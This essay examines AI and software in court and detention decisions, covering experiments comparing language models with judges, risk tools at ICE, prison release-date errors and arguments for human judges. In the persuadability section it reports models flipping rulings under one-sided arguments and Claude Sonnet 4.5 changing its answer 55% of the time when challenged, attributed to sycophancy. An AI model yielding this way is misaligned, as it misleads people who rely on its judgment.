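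There are other reasons for caution. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries, while the judges had the full documents. Running one model a hundred times is also more like asking one person a hundred times than polling a hundred judges. When Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same settings, 24 of the 100 rulings changed.

They also tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's later work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. When they told it to rule as a legal realist, someone who gives weight to moral and practical consequences, it upheld Horvat's conviction every time and added policy arguments for doing so. The defendant's character made a difference only when they told the model to act as a legal scholar. It then agreed more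 often with the conviction of the remorseful man, which they describe as the opposite of the judges' tendency.

Six other models, and GPT-4o at two other settings, gave broadly similar results. In 12 of these 14 set-ups, the rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But the rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro still differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average, and from the judges' by about 60. Gaps that large would be consistent with a model that followed the precedent almost every time, which neither group of humans did.

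Some newer models responded to the defendant's character. Of the eight set-ups that took in the whole file, three favoured the remorseful man and one favoured the other defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that older models missed the sympathetic details because summarising had removed them. That explanation does not fit their design, because those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

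### A rule and a standard

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal, a car accident that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. A driver had badly injured his friend, and her pain, disfigurement and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law did not. The accident happened in one of these states, and both friends lived in the other. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

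Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a clear rule required them to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which had a standard, a looser test that calls for judgment. Under that standard, judges applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived. Klerman and Spamann also varied the accident's location and which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times, giving it all the documents in full.

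They report that judges followed the law 52% of the time and GPT-5 100% of the time. The counts in their appendix confirm both figures:

| Law to apply | Judges who followed it | GPT-5 runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota's standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| **Total** | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Most of the judges had to apply the standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer. The legal materials let a judge consider several connections to a state, including where the accident happened. If Posner and Saran are right, some of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota were using discretion the law gave them. The 52% figure would then be too harsh on the judges, and the Wyoming result would be the fairer comparison, though it covers only 13 judges.

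That defence does not cover all 26 judges. Fourteen wrote that the friends lived in different states because the driver had moved after the accident. The legal test is where people lived when the accident happened, so they made a legal mistake even if their choice of state was defensible.

Other judges may have wanted the injured woman to get full compensation. Only 19 of the 61 judges applied the Kansas cap, although 28 would have done so if all of them had followed the law as the experiment defined it. Two of the three judges who broke Wyoming's rule did so to avoid the cap, citing a public policy exception. The sample is too small to prove that judges in general disliked the cap. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 clearly favoured the more sympathetic party.

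Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every run. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, and two others in 75 to 79%. GPT-4.1 followed it in only 50%, because it always chose the state where the friends lived, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. A court that checked only GPT-4.1's consistency would have missed this problem.

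### Does following the rules make a better judge?

Posner and Saran do not think their results show that a machine would be the better judge. They argue that if GPT-4o's rulings were better than the judges', then so were the students', and hardly anyone would want students to replace judges. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner put the same question to an audience in April 2026 and said that in a close case he would want a human to "flip the coin".

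The comparison with students is weaker than it seems, because the experiment didn't test the reasons people have for not putting a student in charge of a trial, such as inexperience with witnesses and lawyers. A student could be worse than a judge at almost everything else and still apply a precedent better.

Their other argument is stronger. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and judges who bend a rule can prevent results that the public would find absurd or cruel. Models may miss how judges actually decide cases, because they learn from textbooks and published opinions that tell the "official story" that judges simply follow the law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran leave open whether models that follow the law more strictly are becoming better or worse judges.

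A judge's freedom to depart from the rules can help or hurt people facing prison. Judges in Washington State used that freedom to sentence above the guideline range more often as elections approached. A strict formalist would have spared those defendants the extra months, but would also have refused a lighter sentence to someone whose circumstances called for mercy.

### When the better advocate wins

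Both experiments kept the quality of the lawyers' arguments roughly fixed. Real defendants may have an excellent lawyer, a poor one or none. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026, Suttle and Lillis tested how much this matters when a model is the judge.

They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so that both sides had a serious case. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups then ruled on them. Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, none should have won much more than half the time if only the merits counted. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as:

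persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

The score is how far the winner's share of trials is from an even split. An advocate who wins 75 of 100 trials against another has 50 more wins, so the score is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge.

Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the arguments. In a separate test, they let a model rule without any arguments and then gave it an argument for the opposite side only. The results for five of the set-ups were:

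| Model as judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most unequal pairing | Rulings that changed when the order was reversed | Rulings that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 87% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

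The other columns suggest that GPT-5 nano could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones and ruled more or less at random, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. A court would need several tests to determine whether a model's rulings were independent or just random.

A score above zero is not a fault in itself, because a better argument should sometimes win, especially in a hard case. Suttle and Lillis also have no figures for human judges on the same cases, and judges might be just as easy to sway. They asked two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments, and the two agreed on only 100 of 180. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the models did, but the models consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The models may therefore have been responding to features that human lawyers do not value.

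The effect of order is harder to excuse, since order has nothing to do with the merits. Some of the effect may be ordinary inconsistency. Even with no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer in about one run in ten, close to how often its answer changed when the order was reversed. For most of the other models, reversing the order made a clearly larger difference.

The one-sided test resembles what can happen at bail. Utah's judges ruled on the arresting officer's account alone, and in other places a defendant like Daniel may face a prosecutor without a lawyer. The strongest models mostly kept to their first answer after a one-sided argument, but the weaker ones usually switched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was steady when it did not see its earlier ruling, but it changed its answer in 55% of trials when the conversation included that ruling followed by the argument against it. Suttle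 and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

### Exams and newer models

An earlier paper, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025), tested three models on the exam that Poland uses to choose members of its public procurement tribunal. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model called Bielik did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, but all three failed the part where candidates write a judgment, because they cited provisions incorrectly and argued poorly.

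That result is probably a poor guide to current models. GPT-4.1 also did badly on the car accident case, in which GPT-5 made no mistakes, and developers have since released much stronger models than GPT-5. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that the best model now scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. It also describes a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors about 75% of the time.

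Ho and Martin also found weaknesses that a high score can hide. They had a model answer judges' questions from a real appeal about TikTok, and added a question that misstated an important precedent. The model accepted the false premise and reasoned from it. A lawyer who misdescribes a case might mislead a model in the same way. In another test, Claude Fable 5 took 18 minutes to search about 88,800 public comments on a regulation and write a useful memo with citations. But a judge who read only the memo would not have known that the model had looked at only the top ten results of each search.

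### How judges use these models now

In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of federal judges. They asked 502 judges and 112 replied, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Because fewer than a quarter of the judges responded, the true figures could be quite different.

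Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that judges used AI most often for legal research. They chose tools from legal publishers, such as Westlaw and Lexis, more often than general models like Claude or ChatGPT. Ho and Martin think this is a poor choice because the publishers' tools usually did worse in their tests. About a third of the judges allowed or encouraged AI in their chambers, a fifth banned it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy.

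Some judges use AI for tasks closely tied to their decisions. Federal judges have used it to draft jury instructions and questions for hearings. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes a Florida magistrate judge who used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. This can avoid an adjournment if the answer is accurate, but the lawyers may have no chance to correct an error before the judge rules.

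Two of California's largest courts are testing an AI assistant that drafts orders and research reports. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, found that judges had used it mainly in civil cases, but that court documents raised the possibility of extending it to criminal ones. People with a case in these courts will not know whether the assistant is reviewing it. A judge may check a finished draft less carefully than a two-page printout of risk scores, because the draft already contains the reasons for agreeing with it.

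South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing. It is training the model on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million, according to Ho and Martin.

### The untested parts of a liberty decision

In all three experiments, someone had already settled the facts. The war crimes file came with an agreed statement, the car accident file with a previous judge's findings, and the split appeals with a short summary. Bail hearings often depend on facts that nobody has settled. Daniel might say that he missed his court date because the notice went to an old address, and his mother might offer to drive him next time. The judge has to decide whether to believe them. None of these experiments tested how well a model would do that, with or without live witnesses.

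Judges can also ask about what the case papers leave out, and they often use a hearing to press lawyers on points the lawyers have avoided. When Ho and Martin had a model write questions for an appeal, the questions gave each issue about as much attention as the lawyers' briefs did. A model that did the same at a bail hearing would ask mostly about what the officer had chosen to write down.

Sentencing is harder to test. The appeal and the accident case each had two possible outcomes, and the experiments treated one of them as legally correct. A judge who sentences a burglar may be free to choose anything from probation to several years in prison, and there is no agreed correct sentence to compare with a model's choice. Researchers could check whether a model treats similar offenders alike, but it could do so and still be too harsh on all of them.

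## Who answers when an automated system keeps someone in custody?

If a system treated every offender alike but too harshly, someone outside it would have to notice and correct it. Governments have already had this problem with software much simpler than a language model, including a risk tool for immigration detention and programs that calculate prisoners' release dates.

### The tool that stopped recommending release

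Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people it wants to deport, has used the Risk Classification Assessment since about 2013. An officer enters facts about an arrested person, and the tool rates the person's danger and risk of flight, then makes a recommendation. The officer makes the decision, which a supervisor can overrule.

The tool originally had four possible outputs: release on recognizance, release on bond, detention without bond, and referral to a supervisor. According to the complaint, as summarised by Judge Alvin Hellerstein in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (also known as *Velesaca v. Decker*), ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017. ABA Journal reports that an ICE spokesman confirmed the removal of the release option to reporters in 2018 but said the tool could still make recommendations on bond.

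Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the 2017 change by comparing decisions just before and after June 5 of that year. Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. They continued to accept detention recommendations after the tool began making them in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release. ICE changed the flight-risk scores as well, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of removing the option to recommend release.

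In New York, release almost disappeared. These figures, from an analysis Hausman gave the court, cover people whom the tool itself rated as a low danger and a low flight risk:

| Decision | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Release without bond | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detention without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| **Total** | 874 | 322 |

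The fall was much steeper than the national one, so the software probably does not explain all of it. The plaintiffs alleged that ICE's New York office had also adopted its own policy of refusing release.

No detainee could have seen this pattern from their own case alone. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) found it through a freedom of information request and had to sue ICE to get the data, according to the NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender organisation, filed the class action in February 2020, almost three years after the change.

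ICE replied that it had no such policy, and that a supervisor made the final decision in each case after using the tool. It added that 2,108 of the New York office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal 2019 involved people with convictions or pending charges. Hellerstein noted that ICE had not claimed this share rose around 2017, so the share could not explain a sudden fall in releases. He wrote that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". On March 31, 2020, he barred the office from treating anyone more strictly than it had before June 6, 2017.

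The order did not cover people who had already had a bond hearing before an immigration judge. ICE had argued that these hearings were a sufficient remedy, but detainees waited weeks or months for them. According to the complaint, about 40% of those who got a full hearing won release on bond. The immigration judge refused bond to Jose Velesaca, the first named plaintiff, because of his drink-driving record, so a fair assessment by ICE might not have freed him either.

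The order changed little. An ICE official disclosed that the agency had refused to stop using the altered tool, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, a statement from the plaintiffs' side. A settlement in March 2022 required officers to consider each person's release individually and to document their reasoning. In 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. Between the settlement and February 2025, the New York office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%, Newsday reports. That total is lower than before the lawsuit. According to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, ICE had to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the court extended its monitoring by a day for every day that ICE failed to comply.

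### Newer immigration cases

ICE made its largest recent change in detention policy without an algorithm. The agency eliminated bond hearings for many immigrants in a memo of July 8, 2025, recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Villagran (2026) reports in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy by September 2026. The Supreme Court agreed on October 1 to decide whether the government can hold tens of thousands of people without bond hearings, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*.

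Detainees have mostly fought the memo one at a time, through habeas petitions. CBS News' *Inundated by thousands of ICE detainee lawsuits* reports that in November 2026 the Justice Department directed about 2,000 of its civil lawyers to help answer them. The detainees' lawyers at least had a written policy to challenge, whereas the 2017 change was made in the software, and the plaintiffs in *Velesaca* first had to use statistics to prove that a policy existed.

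Software can also affect whom ICE detains in the first place. Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that immigration officers have used since spring 2025, gave two different wrong names for one detained woman in Oregon, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Wired's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are* reports that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street and that, by one estimate, officers have used it more than 100,000 times. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Congressman Bennie Thompson, who said ICE officials told him that a match is "definitive" and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. If that is ICE's practice, a misidentified citizen has no document that would correct the error on the spot.

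Illinois sued over the app in January 2026. According to Biometric Update, the complaint also objects that the government keeps face data, including that of citizens, for 15 years. In February, a federal judge in Oregon ordered immigration agents there to stop making arrests without a warrant unless the person is likely to escape (Rush 2026, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon*). Such an order limits the harm a wrong match can cause, regardless of the app's quality.

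### Miscounted prison time

In July 2002, Washington State's prisons reprogrammed their software after a court ruled that prisoners must get credit for good behaviour in county jails. The new code applied the credits in the wrong order, which gave too much credit to people whose sentences included extra time for something like using a gun. Because of the error, the prisons released more than 3,200 people early over 13 years. The median was 49 days early, according to Northwest News Network, and one prisoner was due to leave 600 days early.

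In December 2012, a victim's family calculated a prisoner's release date and told the Washington State Department of Corrections that its date was wrong, according to the department's timeline. Staff corrected that one date by hand, consulted a lawyer, and scheduled a repair for the next software update, but the repair did not happen for three years. Prosecutors later charged two of the men released early over deaths that occurred when the men should have been in prison.

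After the governor announced the error in December 2015, several people had to answer for it. The Washington State Senate authorised subpoenas and held hearings, described in its *Investigation of Department of Corrections Early-Release Scandal* (2016), and the head of the Department of Corrections resigned. According to MyNorthwest, an investigation report recommended an outside monitor and a rule that senior officials be told of any system-wide sentencing error.

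In Arizona, prisoners were at risk of being released late. A 2019 law let some nonviolent prisoners in rehabilitation programmes earn three days of credit for every seven served, up from one day for every six. Someone who earned credits throughout a two-year sentence would serve about 511 days in prison instead of 626. The state's software could not apply the new formula. StateScoop reports that employees warned their managers and, in 2021, told a Phoenix radio station about the problem.

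Arizona's corrections department admitted that the software could not calculate the dates but denied holding anyone too long, according to Gizmodo. The denial could be true if staff had worked out every date correctly by hand. To check this, a prisoner would have needed to know the new formula, his own programme record and how the department had applied the formula to that record. By 2019, the department had paid more than $24 million to the company that built and maintained the system (Prison Legal News).

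In the federal system, a risk score called PATTERN affects how soon people leave prison. The Justice Department introduced it in 2019, and it uses facts such as age, criminal history and conduct in prison. Under the First Step Act of 2018, prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes, or 15 days once they have kept a minimum or low risk rating over two assessments. Credits can bring an earlier move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Prisoners with a medium or high rating can earn credits but usually cannot use them unless a warden approves. Someone wrongly rated medium or high could therefore complete 360 days of programmes and have 120 days of credit he cannot use, instead of 180 usable days.

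The First Step Act also requires the department to review PATTERN every year and publish the results. The review at the end of 2021 found that the formula overestimated the general risk of reoffending for some minority groups. Scoring mistakes had also put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. The department revised the tool in 2022. A prisoner who disputes a rating or a credit total can complain within the prison system and then file a habeas petition, but he is unlikely to discover a mistake in the formula from his own score.

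### Who can correct the mistake, and who pays

None of these problems was discovered through an appeal, the usual remedy for a judge's mistake. They were revealed by a records request, a victim's family, prison employees and a review ordered by Congress. Finding each problem required either information about many cases or someone who knew how the calculation worked.

Legislators write the rules that the software applies. They can investigate when it fails, as Washington's senators did, and they can change the rules for everyone. But a person in custody cannot sue them for passing a bad law, and a new law may come long after that person's release.

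The agency or court that adopts a tool is usually the most useful to challenge, because it holds the data and can correct every case at once. In immigration, though, federal law restricts what judges can do. They cannot review an officer's discretionary decision to detain, and only the Supreme Court can block the operation of the detention laws for a whole class of people. Hellerstein avoided the second limit by reasoning that he was only telling ICE to follow the law. In 2022, the Supreme Court interpreted that limit broadly in *Garland v. Aleman Gonzalez*, so a similar class action would be harder to win today. This is one reason detainees now file thousands of separate petitions.

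Prisoners find it harder to win damages than to win release. Governments are immune from many damages suits unless they consent to be sued, and a prisoner who sues an official over a late release generally has to prove more than an honest mistake. It is easier to sue an official who knew the release date was wrong and did nothing than one who relied on the date the system showed.

The agency can demand a repair or a refund under its contract with the vendor, but the prisoner is not a party to that contract. Product liability law may not help the prisoner either. A New Jersey court used the PSA in deciding to release a man who then allegedly killed Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that developed the formula, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) that the PSA was not a "product" under the state's liability law. The same reasoning would apply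 to a claim by someone kept in jail because of a bad score.

Vendors can sometimes be sued. In Shelby County, Tennessee, people who said the jhad held them too long after a 2016 software change sued both the vendor and the county, and the case was settled. Responsibility also depends on what the vendor agreed to do. If Arizona never ordered an update for the 2019 law, the state was mainly at fault.

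The official who signs the order is the easiest person to identify, and often the least able to correct the system. A judge who signs is immune from damages. An ICE officer can decide to release someone, but risks being overruled by a supervisor. ICE told Hellerstein that its staff made the final decisions. That was formally correct, but management had changed what those staff did by changing the software.

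### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that machines that learn from data create a deeper problem than an uncooperative agency. Andreas Matthias called it the "responsibility gap" in 2004. The argument assumes that people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee. The makers of a learning system cannot foresee everything it will do, and the people who use it cannot control how it reaches its results. The machine cannot take the blame, because it does not understand what it did and has nothing to lose. So when the machine causes harm, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible.

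The argument fits the detention cases poorly. Someone at ICE chose to remove the release option, and people in Washington and Arizona knew about the errors for years. Many people could have foreseen the harm, but responsibility for it was spread across many people with small parts, and no one person had a clear duty to repair it.

A language model might create a true gap in accountability. Suppose a court lets a model decide bail, and the model detains Daniel because it misreads his mother's offer to drive him to court as evidence that he cannot get there himself. The developer tested the model carefully and never saw this mistake, the court checked the test results before adopting the model, and no official read Daniel's file. The developer, the court and its officials may all have acted reasonably.

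One reply is that a law can assign responsibility to an office before anything goes wrong. It could make the county's chief judge answer for every order the system issues, whether or not the judge was at fault. The court would have to publish error rates, reply to complaints within a fixed time, and pay compensation from its budget for wrongful detention. Employers are already liable in a similar way for many of their employees' mistakes. Daniel would know whom to write to, and the court would have a financial reason to find the error before it affected anyone else.

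Making the chief judge's office responsible does not identify a culprit if nobody was at fault. But a careful human judge can also detain the wrong person without being to blame, and in either case Daniel mainly needs release, an explanation and payment for the lost time. The more practical danger is that a chief judge who could not inspect the model, suspend it or order releases would become a scapegoat for decisions made elsewhere. The law would have to give the office those powers along with the responsibility.

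### A threshold that legislators can vote on

Automation could make officials more accountable than they are now. Every judge who rules on bail detains people above some level of risk, even if the judge never puts a number on it. Together, these private thresholds determine how many people in a state wait for trial in jail, and no elected body votes on the result. If a published formula set the threshold, legislators could debate and change it, and voters could remove them from office over it.

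Take an invented county that detains people by their score for new arrest alone. Of every 1,000 defendants, 650 score 3 or lower, and 16% of them would be rearrested if released. Another 150 score 4, with a rearrest rate of 28%, and 100 score 5, with a rate of 34%. These two rates are close to those in the New Mexico data. The last 100 score 6, and 45% of them would be rearrested. If detention prevents all arrests before trial, the choice of threshold has these effects:

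| County detains people who score | People detained | Of these, would not have been rearrested | Arrests among people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 55 | 180 |
| 5 or more | 200 | 121 | 146 |
| 4 or more | 350 | 229 | 104 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would prevent 42 arrests by detaining 150 more people, 108 of whom would not have been arrested if released. If each of the 150 spent a month in jail, that would total 150 months of detention. Council members can argue about whether that is worth it, and voters can find out how each member voted. Daniel, who scores 5, would stay in jail unless the council raised the threshold to 6.

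Suppose instead that human judges decide, and that half of them use a detention threshold of 4 and the other half use 6. The county would detain about 225 people in every 1,000, though nobody chose that number. If several judges became stricter after a notorious crime, the jail would fill up without any public decision.

The ICE case gives this argument some unexpected support. The software helped put the policy into effect, but it also left a dated record of risk ratings that a court could use against the agency. With those ratings, the plaintiffs could compare how ICE treated low-risk people before and after June 2017. If officers had decided without scores, ICE could more easily have said that the people it arrested had become more dangerous.

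### Hidden changes and political pressure

The public can see a formula only if someone has to publish it. ICE began using its tool in 2012 or 2013, but the method became public only when Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to gain access to the algorithm, published *Manipulating Risk* (2020). They found that political preferences drove the tool, although it was presented as a measure of risk. Congress never voted on whether the tool should stop recommending release. Hausman suggests that agencies should make policy changes in software as openly as other policy changes.

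Publishing the threshold would not be enough, because staff or a vendor can change how the points add up. In the invented county, if a new weighting raised 50 people's scores from 4 to 5, the number detained would rise from 200 to 250, with the threshold still at 5. In its statement, the ACLU accuses ICE of something similar, rating longstanding residents as high risks to discourage release. Legislators would need to control the points as well, and to see a forecast of the effects before any change.

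Few voters would read such a forecast, but few read bail rulings either, and journalists and defence lawyers could explain a table more easily than the habits of a thousand judges. A harder problem is that voters may understand the threshold and still set it unfairly. Noncitizens in detention cannot vote in federal elections, and most states bar people in prison from voting. Arrests of released defendants make the news, while nobody can identify the 108 people who would have caused no trouble. The pressure that lengthened judges' sentences before elections could also lower a county's threshold.

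Direct control over the outcomes of cases also threatens judicial independence. Legislatures already limit judges through sentencing guidelines and mandatory minimum sentences, and a threshold that applies to everyone and takes effect after a public vote is a similar rule. The danger is greater if an official can change the threshold quickly. A governor who wants more people in jail must currently persuade or replace many judges, but with an automated system could simply lower the threshold overnight. Requiring notice, a vote and a delay before any change would reduce this danger, as would letting judges depart from the result.

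Hausman suggests that ICE officers followed the tool so closely because they lack the independence of judges. The 2025 memo met more resistance because hundreds of federal judges, who did not answer to ICE, could each decide whether it was lawful. If a single automated system set to follow the government's reading of the law had decided those petitions, it would have rejected them all until a higher court intervened.

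## Does a person facing detention have a moral claim to a human judge?

Some people would refuse to let a machine jail anyone, even if the government repaired its software, published its thresholds and named an official to answer for the results. Assuming that the machine is as accurate as the best human judge helps identify their objection. In baseball, machines already outperform human umpires. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) reports that human umpires miscall about 8% of balls and strikes, and that even critics of robot umpires admit the machines are more accurate. One critic wrote that the sport was better off living with missed calls, as it had for 150 years. Tradition may be a good enough reason to accept a wrong call in a game, but someone in jail is entitled to a better reason than tradition.

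### Being heard and answered

In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people who demand the rule of law usually want fair hearings more than clear rules. Lawyers for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay, for example, wanted a tribunal where their clients could see the evidence and answer it. Waldron lists ten things the state owes people before it imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on them. They include a lawyer with time to prepare, a chance to confront witnesses, reasons that respond to the arguments, and an appeal.

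The list is based on an idea about dignity. Waldron writes that a person has a point of view and can explain himself, so applying a law to him is not like deciding what to do about "a rabid animal or a dilapidated house". The tribunal therefore has to listen and reply. The person can also argue about what the law means, and Waldron accepts that this makes the law less predictable.

On this view, it would be wrong to decide Daniel's bail by the PSA alone, however good its results. He could correct a fact, but no argument could change the points. A language model is a harder case because it could respond to what he says. If he explained that the court sent his notice to an old address, the model could ask about it and answer him in its ruling. Only one of Waldron's ten items, a legally trained and independent judicial officer, clearly describes a person. A court could offer most of the others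 at a hearing before a model.

A person facing detention might object that a model would not understand him. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, describe the view that machines handle words without knowing what they mean, and remark that it seems to rest on little more than intuition. They also cite tests in which irrelevant, ungrammatical text cut the accuracy of some reading software from over 75% to 7%. Language models have improved greatly since then, and a machine as accurate as the best judge would by definition make such mistakes no more often than that judge does.

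If the model detained Daniel, he would still be in jail without any person having considered whether he should be there. That could be disrespectful even if the ruling answered every point he made. Waldron doesn't argue this directly, since he was comparing courts with secret or one-sided tribunals, not machines. *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law*, the London Review of Books' review of his later work, accepts his emphasis on procedure but doubts that it has much to do with dignity.

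Human courts often fail Waldron's test too. Some rule on bail without a hearing, as in Utah, and others hold hearings that last a few minutes. Half an hour with a language model might give Daniel more of what Waldron values than two minutes with a magistrate. Waldron's defenders can reply that the state should provide a proper human hearing instead, and that it could afford one if it took detention seriously, but that complaint applies first to the courts that exist now.

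### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that people who judge others should be liable to face the same kind of judgment themselves, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could be the defendant one day, so the community is in a sense ruling itself. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, since a machine cannot go to prison and so fails the condition however well it listens.

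In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends without it. One such end could be discouraging judges from approving treatment they will never have to face. A machine has no wish to exempt itself, and the legislators who write its rules can still be arrested under them.

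This reply will not persuade anyone who values shared vulnerability for its own sake, but existing courts provide that vulnerability unevenly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is juries, which do not set bail. A judge can go to prison, as Mark Ciavarella did, but few judges expect to spend a night in the county jail because they cannot raise $500. In immigration cases the roles cannot lawfully be reversed, because immigration judges are U.S. citizens and the government may not deport citizens. A strict requirement of role-reversibility would therefore rule out the present immigration courts. It is easier to defend a weaker requirement that whoever orders detention be the kind of being that knows what losing a year would be like.

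### Mercy and the unforeseen case

That knowledge is supposed to make judges merciful. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle. They would keep some human judgment even if machines outperformed human judges on every measure of results.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, made a similar case in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he thinks AI can be invaluable for managing the documents in a complex fraud case. But he argues that it cannot empathise with people or "their failings and their follies", and that a judge's moral and emotional responses matter alongside logic. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often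 give too much weight to what can be counted.

Some of what people call mercy is accuracy. If a defendant missed court because he was in hospital, a judge who overlooks the missed date is recognising that the rule does not fit his case, rather than excusing him. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) treats being an exception as something a person can claim, and proposes judging a rule by how individualised it is, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. An AI system could in principle do well on all three.

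Other departures from the rules are regular enough that a programmer could build them into a robot umpire. Hasday notes that umpires usually call a ball when a pitch only clips certain parts of the strike zone's edge, although it is arguably a strike under the written rule. Players expect umpires to make this call.

Mercy in the strict sense means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow, although they have no right to it. A program that did this whenever certain conditions were met would be applying another rule. A language model doesn't need a list of conditions, though, and might be lenient for reasons nobody had written down. The person serving the sentence could care whether that was real mercy or an imitation, even though the sentence would be the same length either way.

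Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (2026) describes conscience as the ability to see that a mechanically correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way to avoid it. Most cases hardly need it, but a case that looks routine may turn out to need it. A court that sent only routine-looking cases to a machine would therefore still send it some that require conscience.

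Human mercy is also unequal, and may depend on a defendant's remorse, grooming or race. Defendants who receive less of it might prefer a machine that treats everyone with the same moderate leniency. Nobody is entitled to mercy, so it is an awkward basis for an entitlement to a human judge. At most, it supports a claim that somebody should have the power to be merciful. That person need not be the judge, since governors can already pardon people whom courts have correctly convicted.

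### Consent to public power

The philosopher John Danaher is more concerned with the political system than with the individual case. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand them, and that algorithms threaten this legitimacy even when they produce good results. He considers two solutions, resisting the algorithms and helping people keep up with them, but doubts that either would work unless people gave up other things they value.

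One reply to Danaher is that Daniel never consented to his magistrate either, and that voters know almost nothing about how magistrates decide. A published threshold that legislators had voted on might have more public consent than a magistrate's judgment. Danaher's argument is therefore stronger against systems that nobody can understand than against automation in general.

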